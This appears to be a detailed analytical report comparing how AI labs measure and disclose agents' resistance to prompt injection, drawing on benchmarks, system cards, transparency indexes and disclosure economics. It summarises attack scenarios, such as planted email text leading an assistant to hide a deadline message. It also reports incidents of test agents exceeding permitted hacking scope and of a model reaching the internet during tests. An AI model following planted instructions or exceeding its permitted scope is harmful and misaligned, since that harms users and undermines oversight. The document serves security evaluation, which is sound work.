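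In Meta's tests on the public benchmark AgentDojo, LlamaFirewall cut the success rate of attacks tenfold by combining a classifier that looks for planted instructions with a program that audits the agent's behaviour. Anthropic's browser safeguards cut the rate for Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5%, or about sixtyfold. A safeguard's effect depends on the attacks it faces, so these figures don't show that Anthropic's safeguards are six times as good. Nasr and colleagues showed that a low rate on AgentDojo's static attacks can be weak evidence of security.

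No two of the four labs' figures can be soundly compared, because their tests measure different things. More attempts or narrower error margins would not fix this.

### The benchmark that Anthropic and OpenAI share

Anthropic and OpenAI now both report results on the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark from Gray Swan, the company that also makes the Shade attacker. Anthropic previously used a benchmark called Agent Red Teaming (ART). In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, it announced that it was retiring ART because Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic describes IPI as more realistic and better at separating models after only a few attempts. OpenAI reported IPI results alongside its internal tests in its September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra.

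The benchmark grew out of public competitions. Dziemian and colleagues describe one that Gray Swan ran with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 by attacking 13 models from nine developers. The competition had 18 scenarios in tool use, 15 in coding and 8 in computer use. The agents included email assistants, shopping bots and smart-home controllers, according to Gray Swan's *Your AI agent can be compromised*.

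In one of Dziemian and colleagues' scenarios, the user asks an assistant to check for urgent email, and the attacker controls the text of a marketing message. The attack succeeds if the assistant marks an email about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary. They kept the harmful action close to the assistant's real task, which makes the attack harder to spot than a sudden request to wire money.

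Contestants did not know which model they were attacking. Attempts succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). Contestants spread their effort unevenly, and Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading these rates as measures of security in real use. The order of the models is more credible than the rates, because between 130 and 160 people attacked most of the models, and a model's attack success rate showed no clear link to its number of attackers.

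Dziemian and colleagues turned a competition into a benchmark by sampling up to nine successful attacks for each pairing of model and scenario, 2,679 in all, and replaying them on every model. The choice of attacks had a large effect on the scores. Contestants had found only 44 attacks that worked on Opus 4.5, and between 44% and 81% of those worked on each of the other models. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A benchmark made mostly of attacks on weak models will therefore make strong models look almost immune. Gemini 2.5 Pro was by far the worst model in the live competition, but in the replay the attacks succeeded less often against it (45%) than against Qwen3 VL (53%) or Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51%).

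The versions in the labs' cards use newer scenarios and attacks. Gray Swan kept attacks that worked on several models, which should make these versions harder for strong models.

A model that contestants attacked is at a disadvantage in the resulting benchmark, because some of the attacks were written for it. Anthropic therefore warns in the Opus 5 card that Gemini 3.1 Pro's result is not directly comparable with the others. The older data suggest how large this effect can be. In the replay, about 67 of the 2,679 attacks (2.5%) worked on Opus 4.5. At least 22 of those were among the 44 attacks originally used against it, since at least half of the 44 worked again. Without the 44, the rate would have been about 1.7% or less. By September, Anthropic had stopped reporting results for models that contestants had targeted.

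Training on a benchmark's attacks could raise a lab's score by more than it improves its product's security. Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating lab the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, to help it improve its defences. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI says in its reporting of the benchmark whether it has trained on such data.

A shared test is still worth having despite these problems, because internal tests can mislead buyers about a single lab's models. The three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, called Sol, Terra and Luna, rank in opposite order on OpenAI's own indirect injection tests and on Gray Swan's benchmark. In OpenAI's tests, attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Anthropic reported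 that attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna.

OpenAI uses its automated attacker, GPT-Red, both to train its models and to test them, so its internal results may partly reflect how well a model has learned to resist GPT-Red in particular. That alone would not reverse the order of the three models, but OpenAI's tests also use different environments from Gray Swan's. A buyer choosing between Sol and Luna should give more weight to Gray Swan's result, because its attacks came from people outside OpenAI.

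### Two scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

Even on the shared benchmark, the estimated chance that an attacker breaks GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts is 20.0% in Anthropic's Opus 5 card and 27.0% in OpenAI's Astra card. Anthropic's figure comes from 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, collected in the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI's comes from 1,810 attacks, including some from an April competition.

In September, Anthropic moved to a similar larger set, with 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, and retested two of its models. The table compares the results within 15 attempts. The older figure for Fable 5 comes from an Anthropic chart that The Decoder reproduced.

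| Model | Older set, 1,130 attacks | Newer set, about 1,800 attacks | Implied average on the nine new scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% | 6.5% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% | 14% |

All three models did worse on the newer set, most likely because the test got harder. The last column shows how hard the new scenarios would have to be if nothing else had changed. For Sol, the calculation is (37 × 27.0 − 28 × 20.0) ÷ 9, or about 49%. This assumes that OpenAI's set also has 37 scenarios and that Sol's results on the original 28 stayed the same, but neither is certain. OpenAI notes that its figures for older models may come from later versions of those models.

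The change also affects the comparison between labs. In July, Anthropic wrote that an attacker was ten times as likely to succeed against Sol as against Opus 5. On the newer sets, the success rates are 27.0% for Sol and 4.8% for Opus 5, a ratio of less than six. The 4.8% is Anthropic's figure; the text of OpenAI's card gives numbers only for Sol and Astra. Opus 5 is clearly ahead in both cases, but by September buyers could no longer rely on the claim that it was ten times safer.

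The labs also tested their models with different safeguards. In July, Gray Swan tested the Claude models without additional safeguards and the rival models through their public services, which may have included some. Any such safeguards would have helped the rivals, so they can't explain Claude's lead.

In September, Anthropic began requiring outside testers to leave on the classifiers that pass some risky requests from Fable 5.1 to Opus 4.8. The classifiers did this in 23% of Fable 5.1's runs on the benchmark, and in about half of its coding runs. The handovers made little difference to the score, since one attack succeeded in the 1,653 runs that Opus 4.8 answered and four in the 5,471 that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

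OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled and reported 8.5% within 15 attempts. It doesn't specify which safeguards were on or whether Sol had the same ones, so part of the fall from 27.0% to 8.5% could come from safeguards that would have helped Sol as well. A company that uses its own integration with the model can't tell how much of the improvement it will get.

### Why trends are hard to follow

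Labs have good reason to retire tests that their models always pass, since those tests can no longer show progress, but each retirement ends a series of scores. OpenAI has dropped both its Connectors test and its Search and Function-Calling test because it says recent models saturate them. The 0.963 in VentureBeat's table was a Connectors score. The previous model had scored 0.998, so the failure rate had risen from 0.2% to 3.7%. The retirement suggests that later models recovered, but OpenAI gives no final score in the Astra card.

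Anthropic had also dropped its measure of direct prompt injection by February 2026, arguing that indirect attacks matter more to businesses. VentureBeat agreed with the reasoning but noted that dropping the measure made it harder to compare results between years. Anthropic's older cards included a live bug bounty, in which outsiders attacked the newest model for money. When the Opus 5 card came out in July, Anthropic was still setting up the next bounty.

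Attackers broke Claude Opus 4.5 within ten attempts 33.6% of the time on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The figure for Opus 5 on the newer IPI set is 3.6%. Claude models have probably improved a great deal in between, but readers can't conclude from these figures that the risk fell to about a tenth, because the attacks and scenarios are different.

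Results can also stop being comparable over time even when the test keeps its name. With thinking on and safeguards active, 0.5% of browser attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 in the May card and 0.08% in the July card. The rate without safeguards was 31.5% in both, so the model and the attacks were probably the same. The safeguards had changed, and the July figure is for auto mode. The drop is about five successes in 1,290 attempts. With thinking off and safeguards active, successes rose from zero to one.

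In September, Anthropic cut the browser test from 129 environments to 110. The rate for Sonnet 5 with thinking on and no safeguards fell from 0.93% to 0.28%, and the rate for Opus 5 fell from 3.70% to 2.09%. On the September test, Opus 5 did slightly better than the newer Fable 5.1, which had a rate of 2.64%. Comparing Fable 5.1's September rate with Opus 5's July rate would make Fable 5.1 look more secure.

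The coding results are even more confusing. Opus 5's attack success rate rose almost fivefold between July and September, most likely because of the handover to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 supplied 57% of the valid responses in Opus 5's September test, and the success rate against Opus 4.8 on this test in July was 7.03%. The test is unlikely to have become much harder, because Sonnet 5, which had no responses from Opus 4.8 in its September test, stayed at about 0.3%, with seven scenarios broken both times.

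Gray Swan then trained a stronger version of Shade, for longer and on more varied attacks. It succeeded against Opus 5 in 90.93% of attempts on the same 40 scenarios without probes, and in 18.21% with them. Opus 5 looked more secure than Fable 5 against the old attacker (2.68% versus 9.70%), but slightly less secure against the new one (90.93% versus 86.87%). Anthropic considers the new attacker stronger than real ones are likely to be, but plans to make it the main coding test. Attack success rates in coding tests may therefore be much higher in future system cards than in those of July 2026, even if the models are no less secure.

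The best way to change a test is to run both versions for a while. Anthropic did this with Shade in September, testing the same four models against the old attacker and the new one. It also retested Opus 5 and Fable 5 on the larger Gray Swan set. Without that overlap, outsiders could not have known that Opus 5's rise from 2.0% to 4.8% was part of a general increase.

Some changes in the figures reflect the models rather than the tests. Anthropic's coding results for Opus 4.8 were worse than those for Opus 4.7, and VentureBeat credits the company with disclosing this in the system card.

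### Comparisons that hold up

The safest comparisons are between models in the same table of the same card. In September, Gray Swan's attack success rate within 15 attempts was 1.0% for Fable 5.1, 4.8% for Opus 5 and 6.5% for Fable 5, with the same attacks and with thinking on for every model.

The models' ranking may not carry over to other tests. Sonnet 5 did worse than Opus 5 in July's Gray Swan results (5.9% against 2.0%), but better in the browser test without safeguards in both July and September. The browser results are the better starting point for a company choosing a browser agent.

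The best-supported comparison between labs is that Fable 5.1 resists Gray Swan's attacks better than GPT-6 Astra does. Anthropic reported an attack success rate of 1.0% within 15 attempts, and OpenAI reported 8.5%. The labs' attack sets differ by only six attacks in about 1,800, and both labs estimate the same quantity, averaged across scenarios. Both models came out in September, months after the April competition that supplied the latest attacks OpenAI used. Gray Swan tested Fable 5.1 without Anthropic's protections against prompt injection, while Astra had some safeguards on, so this difference probably favours Astra.

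The size of the gap is much less certain because there are only 37 scenarios. One scenario going from never broken to always broken moves the average by 2.7 percentage points. The 7.5-point gap between Fable 5.1 and Astra must therefore come from at least three scenarios. The 3.7-point gap between Opus 5 and Astra could come from only two, which is too few to choose between them. The 22-point gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol must come from at least nine.

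The average also covers surfaces that a given buyer may not use. Fable 5.1's rates within 15 attempts were 4.1% in computer use, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use. For a company that wants an agent to operate desktop software, the 4.1% is the relevant figure. Gray Swan did not test Qwen 3.8 on computer use, so that model's average leaves out the surface where Fable 5.1 did worst.

The benchmark is also static, so it can miss weaknesses. In Fable 5.1's coding tests, Gray Swan's fixed attacks almost never worked, but 56.87% of the new Shade attacker's attempts succeeded when the probes were off. All of those successes came through the handover to Opus 4.8, and Fable 5.1 resisted every attack on the 2,826 requests it answered itself. The weakness still affects the product, because customers' requests can be handed over in the same way.

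Running Shade on every lab's models would not guarantee comparable figures either. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a Shade test of the Beam model in which Gray Swan replayed 85 recorded agent sessions with an attack planted in each. The report advises caution in comparing models because Gray Swan had trained the attacker against Claude models. An attacker that has learned Claude's weaknesses should do relatively well against Claude, which would make other models look safer than they are.

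For now, a security chief can use Gray Swan's results to rule out weak models. In September, the attack success rate within 15 attempts was between 24% and 53% for most of the non-Claude models Anthropic reported, a gap too large for a few scenarios to explain. To choose between the strongest products, the chief's company would have to run its own attacks on them, on the surface it plans to use and with the safeguards it will get.

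## What the documents leave out, and what outsiders can check

Gray Swan's benchmark covers the models of a few large labs. Many companies buy an agent that another firm built on one of those models, and the makers of most agents publish no safety results. The labs' system cards are much fuller, but the system a lab tests often differs from the one a customer runs. The cards also lack figures on real attacks, some results appear weeks after release, and labs withhold some passages. Outside testers can see some of what is missing, though often only with the lab's cooperation.

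### How little agent makers publish

Staufer and colleagues indexed 30 agents, looking for 45 pieces of information about each. They started with 95 candidates and kept prominent, general-purpose agents that customers can use without programming. They used only information that was public by the end of 2025 and ran no tests of their own. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries and received substantive comments on only four agents.

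Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, including built-in protections, isolation from other systems, test results and known incidents. Across the 30 agents, that makes 240 entries, and Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of them.

| Type of agent | Number of agents | Safety entries with no public information |
|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants with tools | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
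| Browser agents | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Business workflow agents | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |

Only four products had a system card for the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and 23 agents had no public information on third-party testing. The University of Cambridge's press release about the index, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, gives the same three counts, although some of its other totals differ from the paper's. It also reports that 13 of the agents work with very high autonomy, and that only four of those have a published safety evaluation of the agent.

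A system card for the underlying model doesn't fill this gap, because an agent's behavior also depends on its tools, memory and permissions. For example, users of Perplexity's browser agent Comet can't easily step in between giving it a task and the task finishing. Security researchers found several prompt injection vulnerabilities in Comet during 2025, including one that let text on a web page act as a command. Staufer and colleagues found no published safety evaluation of Comet and no third-party tests.

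A missing entry doesn't prove that a vendor ran no tests. HubSpot had a security firm test its Breeze agents by attacking them, but published neither the method nor the results. Other vendors may share their results privately with customers, which an index of public documents can't count. Customers can ask for these results before signing a contract, though small customers may be less likely than large ones to get them.

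### What a completed section is worth

The index is more useful for finding gaps than for judging the information provided. Its completed entries average 14 words, and some may record that a protection doesn't exist, since Staufer and colleagues wrote "None" for a confirmed absence and "None found" when they couldn't tell.

Broader audits of AI documentation have similar limits. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators covering training data, computing power, the model itself and its use after release. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but the 2025 edition used rewritten indicators, so some of the fall may come from the new questions. IBM scored 95, while Anthropic and OpenAI were in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36.

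A few of the indicators cover security, such as whether a company runs a bug bounty that includes the model and whether it discloses major security incidents. Anthropic scored on all but two of the indicators that OpenAI did, and one of the two was the bug bounty. The index also covers whether a lab has published the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat its risk tests, which is a better measure of quality than whether a section is present. Wan and colleagues found that companies often gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests.

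*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) fully automates the scoring of model documentation. Its program searches the web for a model's documentation, and three language models vote on whether each topic is detailed, mentioned or absent. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3. xAI gets about 80% on this scale, although Wan and colleagues gave it 14 out of 100.

Both scores can be right, because they measure different things. The Atlas gives 45% of its weight to safety evaluations and critical risks, and xAI's documentation concentrates on such topics. Wan and colleagues devote 34 of their 100 indicators to the data, computing power and other resources behind a model, and another 36 to its distribution and use. A security chief would learn little from either score, since neither scheme has an item for prompt injection. Google's statement that Gemini 3 had "increased resistance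 to prompt injections" would probably count as a mention in the Atlas, but a buyer can't use it.

Documentation matters even more for open-weight models, because a company that downloads and runs one itself has only the safeguards it adds, not the lab's. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face. Of these, 99.6% had a model card and 75.2% had safety-specific fields. But the study relied on keywords, and a card can contain the right words without any evidence. The paper found that safety sections often warned that a model "may generate harmful content" without describing a test, a failure or the conditions under which safety breaks down. The most popular models were no better documented than the rest.

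### The tested system and the customer's system

Labs often test a model with some of its protections removed. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the jailbreak results come from the model without all of its production safeguards. OpenAI does the same in its tests for disallowed content, to check that the model's own behavior is good enough. This is a sensible way to study one layer of protection, but it should make the results too pessimistic for someone using ChatGPT. Anthropic's results for browser agents with safeguards on are likely too optimistic for a company that connects to Claude through the API.

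With agent builders, part of the system doesn't exist until the customer creates it. HubSpot's customers, for example, choose what a Breeze agent may do. The agent needs approval for its actions by default, but customers can set it to start automatically and work in the background without approval. HubSpot can't foresee every use, so the finished agent will probably go untested unless the customer tests it, and the customer would have to do so without being able to inspect the model.

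A product name may also cover more than one model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), ChatGPT subscribers got a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 August, while the coding tool Codex and the workplace product ChatGPT Work kept the July version. A firm using both ChatGPT and Codex could therefore have two models called GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's card distinguishes them by month, so a buyer should record the month as well as the name.

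Scores for older models can change too. In spring 2026, OpenAI published a score of 0.963 for GPT-5.5 on its Connectors test, but the July card for GPT-5.6 lists GPT-5.5's score as a perfect 1.000. OpenAI takes its comparison figures from recent versions of older models, so a buyer can't tell from the two scores whether GPT-5.5 became more secure or the test changed.

Labs sometimes describe safeguards that aren't running everywhere. Anthropic disclosed a serious case in its August 2026 risk report, which The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* summarizes. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Claude. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced roughly 133 million exchanges. An internal setting had turned off both the blocking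 and the logging that would have revealed the problem.

Anthropic later searched the transcripts with Claude Sonnet 5, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. Nearly all came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the other 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. But Anthropic had overlooked these platforms in its February risk report, and it has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from very low to low. Outsiders had little chance of catching the mistake, because anyone attacking the public product would have encountered working classifiers.

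### Attacks on real customers

To estimate its risk, a firm needs to know how often attackers target agents like its own. System cards report test results and leave that number out. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card states that its results come from offline evaluations except where noted. The labs are well placed to know more, since Anthropic's probes already check incoming content in many of its products. Yet the cards don't report how many planted instructions those probes caught, how many got through or what customers lost.

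Labs do publish some information about real attackers. In a threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 of people abusing Claude, for example to help them hack. The report's cases don't involve strangers hijacking a customer's agent, and because they were selected, they can't be used to calculate a rate.

Real injections are hard to count because the victim of a successful attack may see only a good email summary, and a filter's alerts include false alarms. But OpenAI has shown that a lab can estimate other rare failures from real traffic. For the GPT-5.6 card, it took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5 from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It replaced the last answer in each conversation with one from GPT-5.6 Sol and had an automatic grader label the new answers. From these labels, OpenAI forecast that about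 8.6 in every 100,000 turns would violate its harassment policy. When it tested the method by simulating GPT-5.5 and comparing the results with that model's actual traffic, the estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.2.

The card has no such estimate for prompt injection. One would be harder to make, because the simulation would have to recreate the inbox or website the agent was using, and attacks would be rare. Even a rough figure would help, because firms now have to guess.

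Outsiders may struggle to get basic facts even after an incident becomes public. In July 2026, Anthropic found transcripts suggesting that Claude had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests, and it reviewed 141,006 test runs. A later letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, lists questions the company had not fully answered, including which period, models and types of test those runs covered. Without that information, a reader can't turn the number of incidents into a meaningful rate.

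### Results that arrive after release

OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 card on 9 July 2026, the date that *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) gave for the general release. In the card's tests against known prompt injection attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored a perfect 1.000 on the Connectors test and 0.910 on a harder test of search and function calls, so about 9% of the attacks in the harder test worked. OpenAI later retired that test as saturated, although the score left plenty of room for improvement.

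The results against GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, appeared on 3 August, 25 days after release. TechRepublic reported that Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, compared with 3.77% of indirect ones. In July, buyers could find tougher results for GPT-5.6 in a competitor's document. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 included Gray Swan's results for all three versions of GPT-5.6.

OpenAI describes the GPT-Red tests as a complement to its tests of known attacks, and says it continues to test its models during deployment. It dated the addition so that readers could see what had changed. A rule against updating cards would make them worse, since late results are better than none. But many customers choose a product when it comes out and are unlikely to reread a long document a month later. To meet the Foundation Model Transparency Index's indicator for risk evaluations, companies must test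 before release and publish the results at the same time as the model.

OpenAI also updated its GPT-5.5 card on 24 April to add information about safeguards in the API. Anthropic planned to publish a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 shortly after launching the model. The company's regular risk reports can also be somewhat out of date when they appear. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires one every three to six months and allows the information to be up to 30 days old. The report published on 14 August covered events up to 15 July, 30 days earlier.

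### Redacted passages

Anthropic's policy gives four main reasons for removing material from a public risk report: legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. The company promises to disclose that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief reason for it. In the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, it says it removed text that was commercially sensitive or could help people misuse the model. Some of these reasons are easy to accept. For example, a security chief doesn't need the text of a working attack to know that it worked. Commercial sensitivity is much harder for an outsider to judge, because only the lab knows what the removed text contains.

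Redactions can be extensive. The table of contents in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists one appendix only as "Appendix redacted". In the August report, Anthropic removed the whole account of one incident.

That second case is unusual because Anthropic also published its own model's criticism of the decision. It gave an instance of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal documents, messages and code, and asked whether the draft report left out or redacted too much. According to The Next Web, Claude's review ranked the incident among the most informative about whether the company's models behave as intended. It concluded that Anthropic could have published a less specific account, and that "the public record is poorer for its absence". Anthropic called the criticisms fair. A regulator now knows that important evidence exists and can ask for it, but a 24-minute review by the lab's own model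 does not replace an independent one.

The policy requires an outside review only if the report covers a model that Anthropic considers able to automate or dramatically speed up AI research. The redactions must also be so significant that readers can't properly assess the company's conclusions, and Anthropic's leaders and governing bodies decide whether they are. A heavily redacted report on less capable models therefore needs no outside review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is part of Anthropic's governance, can request one anyway, but it had not done so for the August report.

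When a review does take place, the terms are fairly generous. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they see everything except what the company must withhold to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They may not reveal confidential details such as a model's size or design, but they may criticize the company and say whether the redactions affect their disagreements with it.

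The research group METR has done this kind of work. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns the February report, draws on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark where its conclusions depend on evidence the public can't see. Readers still have to trust METR on those points, but METR has less reason than Anthropic to make the evidence look good.

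Marked redactions are also easier to deal with than silent omissions. The results table in Anthropic's card for Opus 5 doesn't identify the one computer-use scenario that attackers broke, and nothing marks the omission. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought better of the company after reading the 186-page August report, but only "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it", which outsiders usually can't check.

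### What outside testers add

Staufer and colleagues found documented third-party testing for only three of the 30 agents they examined: Claude, ChatGPT and Codex. Wan and colleagues also found that only some companies let outside evaluators test a model before release.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models, and both published their findings in August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through the public API. The labs relaxed some of the safeguards around their models that could interfere with the tests.

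In one test, OpenAI gave a model a secret password and then tried to trick it into revealing the password. Both Claude models and OpenAI's o3 scored perfectly. Claude did worse than o3 and o4-mini on jailbreaks, but part of the difference came from the grading. In one scenario, Claude was about level with o3 once OpenAI had accounted for its automatic grader's mistakes, so a buyer who read only the raw score would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

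Anthropic tested for other problems, such as flattery, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. VentureBeat reported that both labs found reasoning models resistant to jailbreaks, while general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse. That finding deserves more confidence than either lab's results alone, because two competitors reached it with different tests.

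The exercise was less useful for ranking the labs. To test whether models obey the developer's rules over the user's, OpenAI replayed conversations that its red-teamers had developed against OpenAI's own models. Claude did very well, but those attacks might have missed its weaknesses. OpenAI warned that the comparison was not strictly like for like. The attacks in these tests also came from the user, so the results are little help in judging how an agent would handle an attack hidden in a stranger's email. OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 by the time the results came out.

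Gray Swan's benchmark now does part of the same job better, because neither lab writes the attacks.

Government testers have a different advantage in that they don't sell a competing model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses simulated networks to test how well models can hack. In a routine evaluation that began on 25 July 2026, it instructed AI agents to break into three connected environments and named several systems as off limits. On 3 August, it told OpenAI that some models had gone beyond the permitted scope. AISI had identified 19 such events, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol.

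OpenAI disclosed its own two events from this test and attributed the other 17 to "another lab", which it did not name. That lab's customers can't learn from OpenAI's account whether the product they use was involved. The test began 16 days after the planned general release of GPT-5.6, too late to help anyone decide whether to adopt the model at launch.

Governments can also get information before the public does. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6's capabilities to the US government before launch. At the government's request, it first released the model only to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to officials. OpenAI objected to making this arrangement permanent, partly because it keeps the best tools from people who defend computer systems. The preview gave officials influence over the release, but a private briefing doesn't give a security chief any figures to compare.

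Government involvement can lead to much fuller publication. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, took part in the Gray Swan competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe. Attack success rates for named models were published, but the full set of successful attacks remained private. This let buyers compare the models and let the labs work on the weaknesses without giving attackers a list of methods.

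## Why labs publish what they do

Labs have a reason to publish their results when their products resist attack, and to withhold them otherwise. Economists studying ordinary goods once concluded that withholding shouldn't work because buyers would assume the worst, but their argument depends on conditions that attack success rates mostly don't meet. The unmet conditions explain a good deal about what labs publish.

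### Why silence shouldn't pay

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that can each hold up to 100 apples. The seller may stay silent about the contents but may not lie, and buyers can count the apples after the sale. If the seller stays silent, a buyer should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples could have said so and charged more. By the same reasoning, a buyer should take "at least six" to mean exactly six. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number, even when it is low.

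In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for a salesman with several pieces of data about a product. Buyers treat any gap in the data with "extreme skepticism", so the salesman reports everything.

Economists call this process unraveling. Suppose five labs have true attack success rates of 2%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 50%. Each lab knows its own rate, while buyers know the five rates but not which lab has which. Buyers start by assuming that every lab that hasn't disclosed its rate has the average rate.

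| Round | Labs still silent | Rate buyers assume for each | Labs that gain by disclosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All five | 22.4% | 2%, 10% and 20% |
| 2 | 30% and 50% | 40% | 30% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | None |

The lab with the worst rate never has to disclose it, but buyers work it out anyway. If real buyers and labs behaved this way, a law requiring disclosure would give buyers no new information.

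### Why attack rates don't unravel

Voluntary disclosure is incomplete in many markets. Dranove and Jin's *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (2010) lists eight assumptions behind the unraveling result and reviews what happens when they fail.

One assumption is that disclosure has no downside for a lab. Suppose instead that publishing a rate hurts a lab, through staff time or a bad headline, as much as it would if buyers thought its rate was 12 points higher. The three labs with the lowest rates still end up publishing. The fourth and fifth stay silent, because publishing would lower the fourth lab's apparent rate by only 10 points, from 40% to 30%.

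Buyers must also be able to check what a seller tells them. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which is easy to verify, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. Google's claim about Gemini 3's resistance to prompt injection included no rate, so it is closer to the doctor's. Even a precise rate is hard to check if the lab keeps its attacks private. Where buyers can't verify quality, Grossman suggests a warranty against something they can observe, such as a car breaking down. A lab could in theory compensate customers for each successful injection, but a customer who sees only a good email summary won't know that an injection succeeded.

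In Milgrom's model, buyers can tell when the salesman is withholding something, but a security chief often doesn't know whether a lab has run a particular test. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose quality test sometimes gives no clear result. The seller announces good results and stays silent about bad ones, and buyers can't distinguish that silence from an inconclusive test.

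This can help a bad lab a lot. Suppose there are ten labs, two at each of the five rates above, and only one lab in each pair has run the test. The labs that measured 2%, 10% and 20% publish. The other seven stay silent, five because they have no result and two because they measured 30% and 50%. The average rate among the seven is 27.4%, and buyers assume that rate for each of them. Silence therefore makes the lab that measured 30% look slightly better than it is, and the lab that measured 50% look much better.

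Labs also choose which tests to report. Milgrom shows that if a buyer can take in only some of a seller's results, we can expect the seller to report the most favourable ones. The buyer can allow for this by assuming that every unreported result is no better than the worst reported one, but only if the buyer knows how many results there were. Readers of a system card usually don't know how many tests the lab ran. If a lab's scores on five equally good tests ranged from 10% to 30%, with lower being better, it could truthfully publish only the 10%.

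A lab insider has described this kind of selection, though for capability scores rather than security. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the results for Llama 4 "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks.

A product's security can also vary by use, so it may be strong in coding and weak in a browser. Hotz and Xiao (2006) show in *Strategic Information Disclosure* that when products have several attributes and buyers want different things, even a high-quality firm may prefer not to disclose, because better-informed buyers can intensify price competition. This explanation seems weaker for AI labs, which readily advertise the benchmarks they lead.

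The strongest evidence against unraveling comes from an experiment in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), in which a sender had private information and could reveal it to a receiver or withhold it. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld the rest, and on average they predicted receivers' behaviour accurately. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Security chiefs get little such feedback, because they choose products rarely and may never learn a silent vendor's true rate.

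Trade journalists can be just as lenient. VentureBeat published a table that lists a 63.0% attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.5 after 100 attempts and "Not published" in three entries for OpenAI's models. Milgrom's buyer would have assumed the worst about the three missing results, but VentureBeat called both labs' metrics valid and advised readers to ask which test matched their own risks.

Something like unraveling happened on Gray Swan's indirect injection benchmark. Anthropic, which had the best results, published them in July 2026, and OpenAI published its own in September even though they were worse. But Anthropic's July card had already given scores for OpenAI's models, so OpenAI had less to gain from withholding its results. A tester that covers every major product may put more pressure on labs to publish than suspicious buyers do.

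### Headlines and sales

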